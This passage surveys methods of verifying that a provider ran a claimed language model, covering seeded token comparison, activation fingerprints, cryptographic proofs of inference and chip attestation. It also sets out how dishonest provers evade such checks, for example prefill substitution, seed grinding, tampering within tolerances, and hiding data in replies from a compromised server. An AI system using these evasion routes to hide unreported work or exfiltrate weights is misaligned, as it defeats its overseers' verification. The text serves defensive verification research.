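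The seed makes the test much harder to fool. Without it, a verifier can compute the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the prover's tokens, where p is the probability the verifier's model assigns to each token. But many replies have the same average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.50 in the honest run and 0.56 with 4-bit weights. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the 4-bit model's temperature to 0.89, its average fell to 0.46, and the cross-entropy detector did little better than guessing. The average Token-DiFR margin rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05, because the lower temperature moved the choices further from those the seed required.

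Other tests compare the distribution of a vendor's replies with that of a reference model's replies. They don't need the seed, but they need more data and miss smaller changes. Karvonen and colleagues cite one such test that typically generates 100 reference replies per prompt and cannot reliably distinguish a model with 8-bit weights from the original.

### Experiments on three models

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer, in nine configurations:

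- a reference, which was vLLM on one H200 with BF16 arithmetic and a temperature of 1.0
- four honest variants, namely four H200s with tensor parallelism, one A100, four A100s with tensor parallelism, and Hugging Face Transformers on one H200
- four faulty variants, namely 4-bit weights, an attention cache in the 8-bit format FP8, a temperature of 1.1, and the wrong seed

The researchers report a total of about a million tokens per configuration, although their score tables list between 380,000 and 810,000. They tuned each detector on half of the tokens and tested it on the other half.

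The next table shows how often the prover and the verifier chose exactly the same token.

| Prover's configuration | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| One A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Transformers | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| FP8 cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

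The paper summarizes the match rate in honest runs as over 98% of tokens. The two smaller models meet that figure, but Qwen3-30B-A3B falls below it on a single A100 and with Transformers. Match rates are also high in faulty runs. Even with the wrong seed, at least three quarters of the tokens match, because the model often gives one token nearly all of the probability and the noise makes no difference. A verifier can therefore learn little from a short reply and has to look for a small excess of mismatches over many tokens.

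Karvonen and colleagues measure how well a detector works by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens gets a worse score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9993 from 300 tokens. About 21 of every 300 tokens from the 4-bit version differ from the verifier's, compared with at most about nine from the honest vLLM set-ups.

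An auditor who tests thousands of honest replies also cares about false accusations. Karvonen and colleagues therefore report a stricter AUC, which counts only thresholds that would flag at most 1% of honest batches. By this measure, 300 tokens are good but not quite enough, and subtler faults need far more:

| Fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 tokens | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
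| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FP8 cache | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These batches come from a prover with the same fault in every reply. At 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the test applies to the batch as a whole and doesn't show which reply was faulty. A prover who used 4-bit weights for only one request in 20 would raise the average margin by a twentieth as much, so the verifier would need many more tokens to detect the change.

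### When honest set-ups differ

The last row of that table shows the main weakness of the method. A verifier who accepts many set-ups has to pool their results to find the honest range, so the noisiest set-up determines how far a provider using any other set-up can deviate without being detected. This matters a lot for Qwen3-30B-A3B but hardly at all for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, because their honest set-ups all behave alike.

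The Transformers version of this model diverged from the reference more than some of the faulty versions. One token in 100 had a margin above 2.26, compared with 0.52 for the FP8 cache. Karvonen and colleagues considered a difference as large as an FP8 cache's too big to count as noise, and they left Transformers out of their main results. When they put it back, the FP8 cache also became hard to detect. They don't know whether the mixture-of-experts design or the current software causes the difference.

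A statistical test can't determine which set-ups are honest. Someone has to decide that beforehand, and Karvonen and colleagues say the decision belongs to the user. It isn't always clear-cut. The honest run on a single A100 stayed in the pool even though its 99th-percentile margin was 0.61, higher than the FP8 cache's. The detector could probably still separate the two, because it caps large margins and the FP8 cache changed slightly more tokens. As a simpler way to set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues suggest introducing a known change, such as an FP8 cache, into the reference and tolerating anything smaller.

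The temperature fault is hard to detect because it produces only small margins. If the prover uses a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, each score shifts by 0.1 · gᵢ. When this makes token B overtake token A, the margin can be at most

0.1 · (g_B − g_A)

and the noise values of two competing tokens seldom differ by more than about five. In the experiment, only one token in 10,000 had a margin above 0.51. The pooled honest runs had larger margins than that, so by this measure the faulty prover looked more honest than the honest ones. Cross-entropy did detect the fault, since a higher temperature steadily favours less probable tokens.

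An average over many tokens can hide a rare bug. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the two most probable ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin barely changed. When they kept only the largest 0.01% of margins, the detector worked perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several detectors side by side, but a verifier would then have to account for the false alarms of each.

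*SpecPilot* (2026), a paper on automatically finding faster methods of generating text, allows for small differences in its acceptance test. It scores each engine's output with a more precise version of the standard engine. The standard engine's output differed from the scorer's on 0.72% of tokens, nearly all of them near-ties. *SpecPilot* rejects a new engine if its mismatch rate exceeds the standard engine's by more than 0.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. It also rejects one that has significantly more large-margin mismatches, however few mismatches it has in total.

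Matching the prover's set-up was the most effective remedy. When the prover and verifier both used vLLM on an H200, Token-DiFR detected even the temperature fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B within a few thousand tokens. A record of the GPU and software therefore helps a statistical verifier too, because it allows a much lower threshold.

### Fingerprints of the activations

Tokens carry little information about the forward pass, since a small change in the logits usually doesn't change the chosen token. A verifier can learn more from the activations, but they take much more space to store. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer alone produces 4,096 numbers per token, or 8,192 bytes in BF16.

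Activation-DiFR shrinks them with a random projection. From a shared random seed, both parties generate the same matrix P, which has k rows and one column for each activation. The prover multiplies its activations a by this matrix and sends the result, a fingerprint of only k numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations â and measures the distance between the two fingerprints:

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

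Each number in the fingerprint is a randomly weighted sum of all the activations, so a change to any activation is likely to affect it. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that random projections roughly preserve the distances between long lists of numbers. Karvonen and colleagues used fingerprints of 2, 8 or 32 numbers in their main comparison. The prover has to modify its engine to save the fingerprints, but it doesn't have to share the sampling seed.

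Activation-DiFR is much more sensitive than Token-DiFR. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens, where Token-DiFR needed 300. By the stricter measure, its AUC was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. It needed about 16 tokens to detect the FP8 cache, instead of several thousand.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes an earlier fingerprint that uses the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Small activations often result from large positive and negative terms nearly cancelling, so rounding affects them more. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, the exponent matched between two runs for 99.2% of the 64 largest activations, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096. TOPLOC records the largest 128 once every 32 tokens and encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes about eight bytes per token.

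The verifier recomputes the activations and rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, if the remaining bits differ by more than 10 units on average, or if their median difference exceeds 8. Across A100s, consumer RTX 4090s and three versions of the attention code, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. When the prover used a different model, at least 125 differed. Hidden changes to the prompt, such as an instruction to always praise tacos, changed at least 67.

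TOPLOC is less reliable for small changes. Its developers found only a narrow gap between honest BF16 runs and FP8 runs, and they write that a verifier may be able to tell them apart only with the same GPU set-up and attention code. Minor edits to a prompt and light fine-tuning are also hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues blame the single threshold that TOPLOC uses for every model. In their comparison they trained a separate detector for each method and model, and then measured how many bytes per token each method needed to detect an FP8 cache with a strict AUC of 0.999:

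| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both parties on H200s | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both parties on H200s | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, prover on an A100 and verifier on an H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

The prover can get below one byte per token by fingerprinting only some of the tokens. The bottom row again shows that not matching the hardware made the results worse, by much more than the two methods differed.

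### Consistent activations and honest sampling

A matching fingerprint shows that the claimed model produces certain activations when it processes a certain text, but not that the model generated the text. Suppose a prover generates a reply with a small model and then runs the prompt and the reply through the claimed model in a single prefill. The fingerprints from that prefill are genuine, and a verifier who repeats it will find a match. The same would be true if the prover had written the reply by hand. Karvonen and colleagues call such a fingerprint a proof of "reconstructability" rather than of "generation authenticity". Comparing the activations bit for bit wouldn't show that the claimed model generated the reply unless the verifier also repeated the sampling step.

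They argue that the prover gains little from this trick, since it still has to run the claimed model. But prefill is several times as fast as decode, so a prover whose small model is very cheap to run could save more than half the cost of honest generation. *TOPLOC* lists the trick among the things it cannot detect.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model on computers around the world, describes pairing TOPLOC fingerprints with checks on sampling. One check uses the probability that the large model assigns to each token in the reply. In honest replies, most of these probabilities are close to 1. If a smaller model generated the text, a second cluster appears near 0. Another check rejects replies that end too early, since a worker could save effort by stopping short. A reply has to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that the model gave a probability above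 0.1. These checks can expose a crude substitution, but they don't establish that the worker drew each token honestly.

Token-DiFR gets closer to that, because the small model's tokens would have to match those the claimed model selects with the given noise. But the prover must not be able to choose the seed afterwards, because for a one-word answer it could try seeds until one produced the word it wanted. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set the seed for each request, which prevents this. For the highest confidence, they recommend using Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR together.

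They did not test speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Honest servers commonly use this technique, and it uses random numbers differently from ordinary sampling. The server would have to record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement, or an extra token added after a run of accepted ones. The verifier would also need a copy of the small model.

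### Audits of public services

At temperature 0 there is no noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed, and the margin is the difference between two logits. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone can audit a vendor of an open-weight model this way without the vendor's cooperation. If the vendor shares seeds, a verifier can also check any logged request later, at any temperature.

A November 2025 audit tested five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens for each. It compared their average margins with those of local BF16, FP8 and 4-bit versions. Groq's average margin was between those of the BF16 version and the one with an FP8 cache, in line with the near-BF16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised FP8, and its average margin was close to the FP8 version's. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.

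Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the divergence. Their high scores didn't necessarily mean that they had cut corners. In the equation y = f(W, x, θ, s), they had changed x and perhaps nothing else. An average margin shows that something differs from the reference, but the verifier then has to find the cause.

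A dishonest vendor could also evade this kind of audit by running the full model only for requests at temperature 0. All of these methods require the weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that TOPLOC and DiFR work when the verifier has the weights, the full text of the prompt and the sampling seed, and that a customer of a closed model has only the part of the prompt they wrote. A company can still use these tests on its own servers.

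### Honest 4-bit models

A statistical test also gives misleading results if the reference doesn't match the claim. In 2026, *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested Token-DiFR against an attack in which someone prepares weights that match a clean model at full precision but behave maliciously after quantization. The verifier had a trusted full-precision copy and could send requests to the 4-bit model, but couldn't inspect its weights. The experiments covered three small models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of malicious behaviour, including generating insecure code.

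Token-DiFR flagged the malicious models, but it also flagged honest 4-bit models, because quantization alone had changed their tokens enough to exceed the threshold. The paper fixes this by comparing each served model with a clean baseline at the same precision. The test then flagged every malicious model and none of the clean ones.

Whether the original result was a false alarm depends on what the prover had claimed. A test that flags 4-bit weights is correct if the vendor advertises BF16, but if the vendor openly serves a 4-bit version, the verifier has used the wrong W. There are several ways to quantize a model to 4 bits, so the prover has to report which one it used before a verifier can build the right baseline.

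### What fits inside a tolerance

Any test that accepts small differences between honest provers' results also accepts tampering that causes differences of the same size, and how much a prover can do within that margin varies widely. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) studied a related problem, in which a verifier rebuilds a quantized weight file from the original weights. If honest provers' computers all produce the same file, comparing hashes exposes any change. Otherwise, the verifier has to allow for the differences, and a cheater can alter a small share of the weights unnoticed. In the paper's tests, the smallest detectable change was between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights, and it grew with the range of computers the verifier had to accept.

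The tolerance can also be far too wide. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) tested a low-power chip that converts text into vectors for search. The chip's quantized arithmetic differed so much from the FP32 reference that a verifier would have to accept vectors up to 38 degrees off the correct direction. These errors hardly affected honest search results, but an attacker who controlled the vectors could use the tolerance to push the right document out of the results for essentially every query. In a test on the device, the attack reduced the share of questions that a language model answered correctly from 0.75 to 0.35. This is an extreme case, since two runs of a language model in BF16 differ far less, but it shows that a tolerance can be harmless in honest use and still leave room for an attack.

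Song describes how a prover running a language model can skip tokens that receive very little weight in attention, as long as leaving them out changes the result by no more than rounding would. Song estimated the most computation this could save on Qwen3-4B, assuming the prover knew in advance which tokens to skip. If the verifier compared only the outputs of attention, the saving was 12–15% of all computation with 4,000 tokens of context, and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000. Checking one more intermediate value, the total from which attention computes its weights, reduced the saving to 6–8% and 19–37%.

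A customer would lose little from such shortcuts, because the answers would be about as good. Under an agreement between states, however, the prover could use the saved time for unreported work. An exact comparison would expose the shortcut unless skipping the tokens changed no bits.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that checking replies against a re-run with the same seed limits the information a compromised server can hide in them to a small fraction of what they could otherwise carry. That may be enough for a company trying to slow the theft of its model. Cankaya wants the limit to be zero, because a covert adversary would use any remaining capacity. A limit of zero requires the seed and run conditions to determine a single valid reply, with no near-ties for the prover to choose between.

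## The case for cryptographic proofs or hardware attestation instead of re-running

A verifier who re-runs a model needs its weights, the prompt and the reply. A company with a closed model will not give customers its weights, and a state may refuse to show a rival either its weights or its users' conversations.

A cryptographic proof could show which model produced a reply without anyone re-running the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider could commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that these proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of what software it loaded, takes far less computation but, unlike a proof, requires trust in the chip.

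### How a proof of inference works

The prover starts by publishing a commitment to the weights, a short value such as a hash that fixes the data without revealing it. For each request, it then goes through these steps:

1. It runs the model and records the intermediate numbers, which together form the trace.
2. It commits to the trace, so it cannot change an entry later.
3. It answers random challenges about equations that the entries must satisfy if the model ran correctly.

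A method for checking matrix multiplication, published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977, shows why random challenges work. Suppose the prover claims that Y = WX. Instead of multiplying the matrices again, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

Yr = W(Xr)

Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and X the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 10), Yr and W(Xr) both equal (239, 543). If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, Yr would be (239, 553) and would no longer match W(Xr). A false Y could still pass if r happened to be unlucky, but the chance is tiny when r is made of large random numbers.

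This check still requires the matrices, so modern proof systems add the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to claims about single values that the prover can open from its commitments. For exponentials and similar functions, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table. The prover usually derives the challenges by hashing its earlier messages, so it can generate the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

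### Why the function must be exact

These equations relate whole numbers, and floating-point inference doesn't fit them well. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that floating-point results change with the kernel, the batch shape and the order of addition, so a proof can't treat the output as a single function of the weights and the prompt. One could write equations for a particular GPU's rounding, which Cankaya's emulator reproduces in software, but the proof would have to cover every truncation in every block of every sum. Most developers of proof systems replace the model with an integer version instead.

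Integer arithmetic needs care too, because proof systems calculate modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, the false statement 3 + 5 = 1 passes as true. A prover could use this wraparound to change the computation while still satisfying every equation. Sable uses the prime 2,130,706,433, and Solberg proves bounds that keep the two sides of each equation close enough that if they are equal modulo p, they are equal as integers. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2²⁹, about a quarter of p.

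Each step must also allow only one output. If an equation accepted any value close to the correct one, the prover could choose among those values, just as it can within a statistical verifier's tolerance.

### Sable

Sable, released by MoonMath.ai in November 2026, proves that a committed integer model generated a particular reply, bit for bit. The model's weights are integers from −127 to 127. As in other integer engines, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Each row of activations has its own scale, so other requests in the batch can't affect its rounding. Decode and prefill give the same logits, so the prover can run the prompt and finished reply through the model in one pass and prove that pass.

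The proof also covers sampling. The customer sends a random number, and a hash of that number, the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings gives the seed. The integer model assigns each token a whole-number weight:

pⱼ = 4,096 · exp(−(z_max − zⱼ)/T), rounded to the nearest integer

Here zⱼ is the token's logit, z_max is the highest logit and T is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have weights of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, for a total of 7,168, and the seed gives the fraction 0.6. The target is 0.6 × 7,168, which rounds down to 4,300. The first token covers 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 6,143, so the second token is the only valid choice. The reply must also end with a stop token or at the maximum length, or a server could cut answers short and still produce a valid proof.

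Solberg tested three models on one RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory. The overhead column compares proving time with the time Solberg's own engine takes to run the integer model.

| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Overhead | Proof size | Verification, one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50× | 135 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 41× | 346 MiB | 40.2 s |
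| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 53× | 165 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 668.7 s | 50× | 477 MiB | 55.8 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 17× | 106 MiB | 20.2 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 265.7 s | 21× | 220 MiB | 29.5 s |

The overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B is low partly because Solberg's engine decodes this mixture-of-experts model inefficiently, which makes the baseline slow. The model's 4,096-token proof takes 41 times as long as reading the prompt alone. For Qwen2.5-32B, the overhead rises to a factor of about 90 if the baseline is an ordinary 8-bit model in SGLang.

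The replies in these tests were only 16 tokens long, but longer replies would probably not make proving much faster relative to inference on a busy server. Solberg's engine spends about 2.4 seconds per request on a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply when it handles 32 requests at once. Proving that many tokens at the measured rate would take more than 40 times as long. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof for Qwen2.5-32B at 6.4 cents, which is affordable for an occasional audit but not for every message.

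Proofs have become much faster. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an A100. In 2025, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU. As recently as March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues cited zkLLM's timings in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* and wrote that full proofs "still appear to be infeasible". On Qwen2.5-32B, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though it runs on a newer GPU and, unlike zkLLM, doesn't hide the weights.

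### What the integer model loses

To prove its replies, a server has to generate them with the integer model, because a reply from the original BF16 model would usually contain tokens that the integer model would not have chosen. The next table compares the two versions. Higher perplexity means a model predicts text less well, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Same most probable token | Perplexity | MMLU, BF16 and integer | GSM8K, BF16 and integer |
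|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | +8.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | +6.6% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | +1.9% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

An FP8 version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with BF16 on 95.5% of tokens and raised perplexity by only 0.7%, so most of Sable's loss doesn't come from using 8 bits alone. Solberg traces about a third of the gap for this model to the queries and keys, the numbers that attention multiplies to get its scores. Storing them in 12 bits would recover that third, but Solberg estimates proving would take 30% to 68% longer.

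The integer model is about as fast as an FP8 one for a single user. With 32 requests at once, it decodes at 79% of the FP8 speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Some inputs could push a number outside its permitted range, in which case the function has no defined output and the server can't answer. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 adversarial sequences, but someone who knew the weights could search for one.

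### Keeping the weights and prompts secret

A verifier can check a Sable proof without having the weights, but each proof reveals small random parts of an encoded copy of them. Any half of that copy is enough to reconstruct the weights, and a customer would have half after about 19,000 proofs. The customer also has to see the whole prompt, including any system prompt the company added.

As built, Sable therefore suits open-weight models, which verifiers can also re-run. Anyone with a suitable GPU could re-run the integer model in about two seconds and compare the tokens exactly. Sable's practical advantage over re-running is that the verifier doesn't need such a GPU.

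A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anthropic's FlashProve, published on 2 November 2026, uses such proofs to hide the weights. It proves inference on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. On one H100, it takes 223 seconds to prove 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, and each proof is about 19 MB. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg compares the two systems in detail.

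FlashProve proves less about each reply than Sable does. By default, a proof covers only the most probable next token after the given text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a server that cuts a reply short can prove the shorter version. Its developers proved the protocol secure in the proof checker Lean, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

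Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to work with the floating-point engines that companies already use, including their batching, prefix caching and random sampling, and to keep hidden prompts and reasoning secret. If it works at scale, companies would not have to serve an integer model. However, its checks must allow for rounding, which leaves a prover some freedom to alter the results that an exact function would remove. Song tested the checks on about 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic from five models and found no false rejections. The largest complete test in the paper's summary is much smaller than Sable's. It took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the zero-knowledge argument for that version is unfinished.

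noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* covers Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. Attestable's early system handles up to 16,000 tokens and also converts matrix multiplications to integer arithmetic.

### Proving a random sample of the layers

A prover can save time by proving only part of each run, as long as it can't predict which part. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the model into chunks of roughly half a layer each. The prover commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks before a random draw selects which chunks it must prove. It also always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer.

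The prover covered five of Llama-2-70B's 163 chunks: the first, the last and three chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds on a CPU server with 2 TB of memory, and the verifier checked the 4.3 MiB proof in 46 seconds without the weights. On the smaller TinyLlama, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving all of them.

The saving comes at a large cost in certainty. If b of the M chunks that the draw can select are false, and the draw selects s of them, the chance of selecting at least one false chunk is

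p = 1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the 70B model, M is 161:

| False chunks | 3 sampled | 20 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 66.3% |
| 80 | 87.5% | over 99.99% |

A vendor that replaced all the weights with 4-bit versions would almost certainly fail an audit because nearly every chunk would be false, but someone who altered a single chunk would usually pass. Lim and Yong calculate that an even chance of catching that chunk would take 37 independent audits, and a 95% chance would take 160. Such audits may deter a vendor who cheats routinely, but they give little protection against a prover who needs to cheat only once.

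A prover can also cheat if the challenge comes only from a hash of its own commitments. It can make a false trace, see which chunks the hash selects, and try another trace if the selection is unfavourable. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, so a prover could evade a sample that catches 99% of false traces after about 100 attempts, in little more than a second. Lim and Yong propose that the auditor register a single set of commitments for each request and then supply a fresh random number. Their software accepts such a number, but someone else has to build the registration service.

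Even a proof of every chunk would be less exact than Sable's. The equations for normalization accept a small range of values, and Lim and Yong have not shown that all values in that range lead to the same tokens. Their system also proves an integer version of the model. For TinyLlama, the integer and floating-point versions agreed on the most probable token at about 85% of positions. An early version of the conversion kept only 12 bits of the activations passed between layers, and the model generated nonsense, which a valid proof would still have certified as the correct output of the committed model.

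### Testing random paths through the network

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the prover's work further by checking individual activations. In their description of a network, each activation is

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ · aᵢ)

where the sum covers the activations that feed into aⱼ, the w's are weights, and φ is a fixed function. The prover commits to the whole trace. The verifier picks a random number in the output, asks the prover to open it and everything that feeds into it, and checks the formula. It then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the prompt.

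The first design tested single activations anywhere in the network. In experiments, discrepancies usually appeared only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would pass even when the output was wrong. A complete path always includes the late layers and ends at the input, which the prover can't change.

The prover only has to hash the trace and open a few entries, which takes milliseconds, but the verifier loses most of the certainty of a proof. The security argument covers a server that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. A 4-bit version of the same model may behave too similarly for the argument to apply. For a server that constructs a false trace by other means, the evidence of security is experimental. Anchuri and colleagues tried several attacks on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, including using gradient descent to find activations that would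 fit a false output. None escaped detection, but a cleverer attack might. The opened values also reveal information about the model.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but selects whole layers, favouring those that matter most for the output. The paper reports that this adds 0.97% to the prover's running time on Llama 2. It describes the guarantee as statistical, and notes that checking the commitments doesn't by itself establish where the committed values came from.

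Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method for two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers disagree about an answer, a referee finds the first step where their traces differ by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, and checks only that step. A trace of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. This restores certainty with little extra work, but it requires two honest servers to produce identical traces. If they rounded differently, the referee would find a difference even though neither had cheated.

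### Attestation by the chip

Attestation avoids the computation needed for a proof and doesn't require an integer model. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. If the signature is valid and the hash matches software the verifier has approved, the verifier knows what the server loaded. That software can then sign a record linking the hashes of the weights, prompt and reply.

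Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describe a system of this kind, called confidential inference, which keeps data encrypted except inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy. Anthropic aims to protect its model weights from theft and its users' data from exposure, but an outside verifier could use the servers' signed statements too. The server can keep its usual GPU kernels, and the verifier doesn't need the weights or the text.

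The signature shows which program the server loaded, and from that the verifier infers that the output is correct. If the approved program has a bug like those Anthropic found in 2025, the attestation will still be valid. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone with its certification key could certify a fake chip. A hidden flaw in the chip's design could also let someone extract a real chip's key and use it to sign any statement.

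A customer may reasonably accept these risks, but a rival state has less reason to. The prover has the chips in its own buildings and can take months to attack them with laboratory equipment. According to noze, the H100's attestation does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks. A government may also suspect that a manufacturer based in the other country would help that country cheat. Inspectors could guard the chips or check them for tampering, but the verifier would then rely on physical security as well as the signature.

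Attestation can also serve a narrower purpose alongside exact re-running. In EigenAI's disputes, the protected hardware only keeps the prompt secret, and the committee checks the answer by comparing outputs. If that protection failed, the prompt could leak, but an honest committee would still detect a false reply.

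## What information must be reported

Exact re-running avoids the computational overhead of a cryptographic proof and doesn't require trusting the chip's manufacturer, but the prover has to report the conditions of each run in enough detail for the verifier to recreate them. An honest run can fail the check if the record omits a condition that affects rounding. The check also can't detect a false report about a condition that has no effect on the numbers.

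### Cankaya's five items

Cankaya asks the prover to record:

1. The GPU model. It determines how the tensor cores add products and what the special circuits return for exponentials and square roots.
2. The exact weights, in the number format the server uses. Two 4-bit versions of a model made by different methods count as different weights.
3. How the model is divided among GPUs, which determines how the partial sums combine. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, so the prover reports the arrangement for each.
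4. The software versions and any custom kernels. The CUDA toolkit, PyTorch, the attention code and the quantization library together determine which kernels run and in what order they add.
5. The batch size at each forward pass. It affects the shapes of the matrices, and so the library's choice of kernel.

Only the fifth item changes while the server runs, and its log is small. A server that makes 50 forward passes a second would record about 4.3 million integers a day, which take up less than 10 MB at two bytes each.

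The list covers only what affects rounding. Cankaya deliberately leaves out how the engine chooses tokens, so the list omits the sampling settings and the seed. It also omits the prompt and the reply, which are part of the claim itself. A verifier needs exact records of all of these too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to testing and running such models, calls for the raw bytes of the prompt, the version of the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), the exact conversation template, the stop conditions and the state of the random number generator. The template is easy to overlook, and two vendors in the audit of Llama 3.1 8B services used an older one.

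Even the right seed may not reproduce the reply. Xin and colleagues tested random sampling with fixed seeds in SGLang's deterministic mode. A request's results changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a top-p filter, but not when every request used plain temperature sampling. For this engine, a complete record would have to include the sampling settings of the other requests in the batch.

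One integer per pass is enough only if prefill and decode run separately. Under continuous batching, a single pass often contains both. Suppose a pass generates one token for each of three requests and reads 509 tokens of a new prompt. The batch size is four, but the main matrices have 512 rows instead of the four rows they would have if every request were in decode. For such mixed passes, Cankaya says in a footnote, the prover must also record each request's sequence length and whether it is in prefill or decode.

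### Conditions missing from the list

The formula that Xin and colleagues use to define batch invariance, y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B), provides a checklist of what an output can depend on:

| Symbol | What it covers | Covered by the five items? |
|---|---|---|
| x, s | Prompt and seed | No, by design |
| M | Model code and weights | Yes |
| D | Engine version, GPU type, division among GPUs | Yes |
| T | Settings the operator fixes before serving | Not by name |
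| B | Other requests, position in the batch, use of the prefix cache | Batch size only |

The gap at T is easy to close, because a hash of the software package and the settings used to launch it would cover most of D and T in a few lines. The settings are needed because version numbers don't show which options the operator turned on, such as the vLLM setting for atomic additions in the Marlin kernel. Alves and colleagues require operators of the EigenAI service to identify the whole package by its hash, because a version label can later point to different contents. They also require exact CUDA and driver versions and forbid automatic tuning.

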